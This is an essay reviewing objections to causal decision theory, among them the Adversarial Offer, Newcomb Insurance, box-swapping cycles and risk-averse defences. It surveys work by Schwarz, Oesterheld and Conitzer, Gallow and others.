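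Continuation is the most common definition of dynamic consistency, but Schwarz doesn't see why it should matter unless it is rational to carry out the plan in the first place. That seems right, and it makes implementation the more important test. But failing that test is a weaker objection than the seller's offer, because an agent who fails it may lose nothing, and in Newcomb Insurance with the coin she gains.

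### Would tossing a coin prevent the loss?

A buyer who chose between B1 and B2 by flipping a coin the seller couldn't predict would find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. A causal theorist might therefore say that the seller's scheme works only against people who can't randomise.

But CDT gives the buyer no reason to prefer tossing the coin. She values the toss at the average of her values for the two boxes, so she never values it more than the box she prefers. If she values the boxes equally, she might toss the coin, but she could also break the tie alphabetically. The seller may also remove the tie by adding a penny to one box.

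Oesterheld and Conitzer also let the seller watch for coins. If he sees her toss one, he removes the money from both boxes, so buying at random costs her $1. She therefore chooses without tossing a coin and is as predictable as before. A causal theorist could answer that an ideal agent would randomise without anyone noticing, but this is a very demanding requirement. A computer program that always makes the same choice in the same situation can't meet it, and a seller who has the program's source code can predict its choice perfectly. If following CDT required an agent to be unpredictable, such a program couldn't follow it.

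### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Some causal theorists reply that the buyer stops thinking too early. Joyce makes this complaint in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* about earlier counterexamples in which agents regret whatever they choose. He argues that CDT doesn't require an agent to choose before she has used all her information about what her acts would cause. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that some of this information can come from deliberation. An agent who notices which way she is leaning learns something about what a predictor foresaw.

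On this deliberational version of CDT, the agent goes through a cycle:

1. She calculates the expected utility of each act from her present credences.
2. She becomes a little more confident that she will perform the act that looks best.
3. She adjusts her credences about the prediction to match.
4. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

In *Death in Damascus*, a causal agent who deliberates ends up equally likely to go to either city and indifferent between them. In the adversarial offer, deliberation doesn't stop the buyer from buying a box. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, he is equally likely to have predicted either of the two things she didn't do. If she starts with no preference between the boxes, deliberation makes her certain that she will buy one and equally likely to buy either. Her credence that each box contains money is then about 56%, so each seems worth $0.69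 more than its price.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes by what the buyer believes before she deliberates. He requires that an act still look best when she chooses it. This makes less difference than he suggests, because their argument for the $0.50 works for any credences she might have, including those she ends with. But he is right that she couldn't be satisfied with her purchase, because none of her three options is ratifiable. If she is sure that she will buy B1, she thinks it is probably empty and expects to gain at least $1.25 by buying B2 instead, and the same is true with the boxes reversed. If she is sure that she will buy nothing, she expects to gain at least $1.25 by buying either box.

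Schwarz concludes that the causal agent should remain undecided and let something other than a rational choice determine what she does. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she does as well as someone who decides by tossing a coin the seller can't predict. She then makes a profit on Tuesday, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an evidential agent.

Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee how it will end. The undecided buyer expects to lose money, but picking either box looks profitable to her. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively best in this case, though his ratifiability requirement rules it out. Alternatively, he suggests that each of her options may be neither rationally permitted nor rationally forbidden. She might then reasonably pay the $0.20 if she expected to buy a box anyway. On this view, the theory gives no advice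 in a simple commercial transaction. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that the version of CDT they study, which relies on ratifiability, works badly when agents can't randomise.

Even a ratifiable act can be a terrible choice, as Schwarz shows in *Decision problems without equilibria*. The god Dionysos will mildly annoy a traveller in Aleppo or Damascus if he predicted that the traveller would go there. If he predicted Homs, he will poison everyone in the other two cities. Another god will torture the traveller in Homs whatever Dionysos predicted. Going to Homs seems to be the only ratifiable choice, because a traveller who decides to go there expects to be poisoned in either of the other cities. Schwarz isn't sure whether to accept this or to allow the traveller an unratifiable choice.

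Gallow has looked for theories whose advice doesn't change as an agent makes up her mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, he argues that no plausible theory of this kind satisfies Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which is related to the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing. A causal theorist who wants stable advice may therefore have to give up part of what made CDT attractive.

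### Paying $60 to swap boxes

Gallow also describes a more troubling series of choices in *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent takes box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A perfect predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with, and has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor foresaw that she would keep it, A is worth nothing and B is worth $100. If it foresaw that she would swap, A is worth −$100 and B is worth nothing. B is worth $100 more in both cases, so she pays the $60 to swap and ends up with an empty box, a certain loss of $60. She could have lost nothing by starting with B and keeping it, as an evidential agent might.

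Schwarz answers that the predictor favours evidential agents, as in Newcomb's problem, because the causal agent's first box contains a bill. But the agent could have avoided the loss by keeping whichever box she took first, since the predictor would have foreseen that too. Gallow compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons among the agent's successive selves, in which each acts rationally and all end up worse off. Schwarz rejects this explanation because both selves want the same total payoff, and such tragedies don't arise among people who care only about the group's total. His objection also limits his own comparison of Newcomb Insurance to a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the agent's two selves share an aim there as well.

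In a discussion with Gallow below his post on dynamic consistency, Schwarz agreed that the continuation condition seems to fail here if we also count acts that result from indecision. Permissive CDT may therefore be less consistent than his proofs suggest.

### Could anyone make these offers?

Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance outside science fiction. He imagines a participant who chooses between the two plans that bet on a wrong forecast. She uses a button to switch a display between one box and two, and her choice becomes final when a hidden timer runs out. Since each plan looks worse as soon as she leans towards it, she keeps pressing the button. Her final choice depends on exactly when she presses it, which could change if she fidgeted or thought about dinner. Neal concludes that she is in effect randomising, so forbidding participants to randomise would amount to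 forbidding them to use CDT. He thinks even an 80% accurate predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. If it did, she might be the simulation, and the only ratifiable plan would then be to take one box and bet that the forecast was right.

Neal asks whether the same argument would show that nobody could make the Adversarial Offer. It would have to show much more, namely that no seller can predict buyers' choices with more than 50% accuracy, since any accuracy above that is profitable. The rock-paper-scissors program suggests that people's choices follow patterns even when they want to be random. The argument also seems unlikely to apply to a deterministic program whose code the seller has read.

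### Is the causal buyer taking too much risk?

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) defends CDT by arguing that cases like this exploit people's dislike of risk. It discusses the Frustrater, a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. A causal agent always expects at least $50 from one of the boxes, but people who take a box usually find it empty.

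Solomon uses a formula by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The agent starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) is p², good but uncertain outcomes count for less than in a standard expected-value calculation. Suppose she is 50% confident that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope, and 25% confident for each box. Then a box is worth 50 × (0.75² + 0.25²), or $31.25, and she takes the envelope. With a 90% accurate predictor, deliberation leaves her about 85% sure that she will take it.

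Risk aversion also helps in Spencer's Two Rooms, which resembles the seller's offer to cancel. One room contains $35 and the other the Frustrater. An ordinary causal agent takes the $35, because she expects that in the other room she would pass up the $40 envelope for a box that is probably empty. A risk-averse agent who expects to take the envelope enters the Frustrater's room and gets $40.

The defence works less well against the Adversarial Offer. If q is the buyer's credence that a box contains money, buying that box is worth −1 + 3r(q) dollars. When q is one half and r(p) is p², this is −$0.25, so she refuses at first. But the more confident she is that she will refuse, the more likely she thinks it is that both boxes contain money. If she keeps deliberating and the seller's mistakes are evenly spread, she ends up about 95% sure that she will buy a box. Refusing would be ratifiable only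 if she were extremely risk-averse, with r(p) something like p⁹. The defence works better against the Frustrater because a predictor who foresees the safe choice puts only $50 in each box, not much more than the envelope holds.

### Keeping two-boxing without buying a box

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two further ways to change CDT. One has the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan she would have chosen on Monday. Refusing both offers is better than paying the $0.20, so she avoids the sure loss. But this doesn't help if the seller comes only on Tuesday. It also makes her choice depend on seemingly irrelevant details. For example, if on the day before Newcomb's predictor examined her she had to decide whether to eat a peppermint, she might have to one-box, because her plan would start early enough to influence the prediction.

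The other option is to drop the assumption that she has a single credence for each prediction. She could consider several sets of credences and judge each act by the set on which it does worst. If B1 is probably empty on one set and B2 on another, both purchases look bad and she refuses. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. Buying a particular box from the seller, by contrast, is better than refusing only for some of his predictions. The Adversarial Offer is therefore an objection to maximising causal expected utility with a single set of credences, but not to the dominance argument for two-boxing.

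This proposal also has trouble when the buyer is sure she will refuse. If she trusts the seller to be right 75% of the time, then each box is at least 75% likely to contain money on every set of credences she can reasonably consider. Even by her pessimistic standard, buying one now looks worth at least $1.25. An evidential agent who refuses also thinks both boxes are probably full, but that gives her no reason to buy one, because buying it would be evidence that it was empty.
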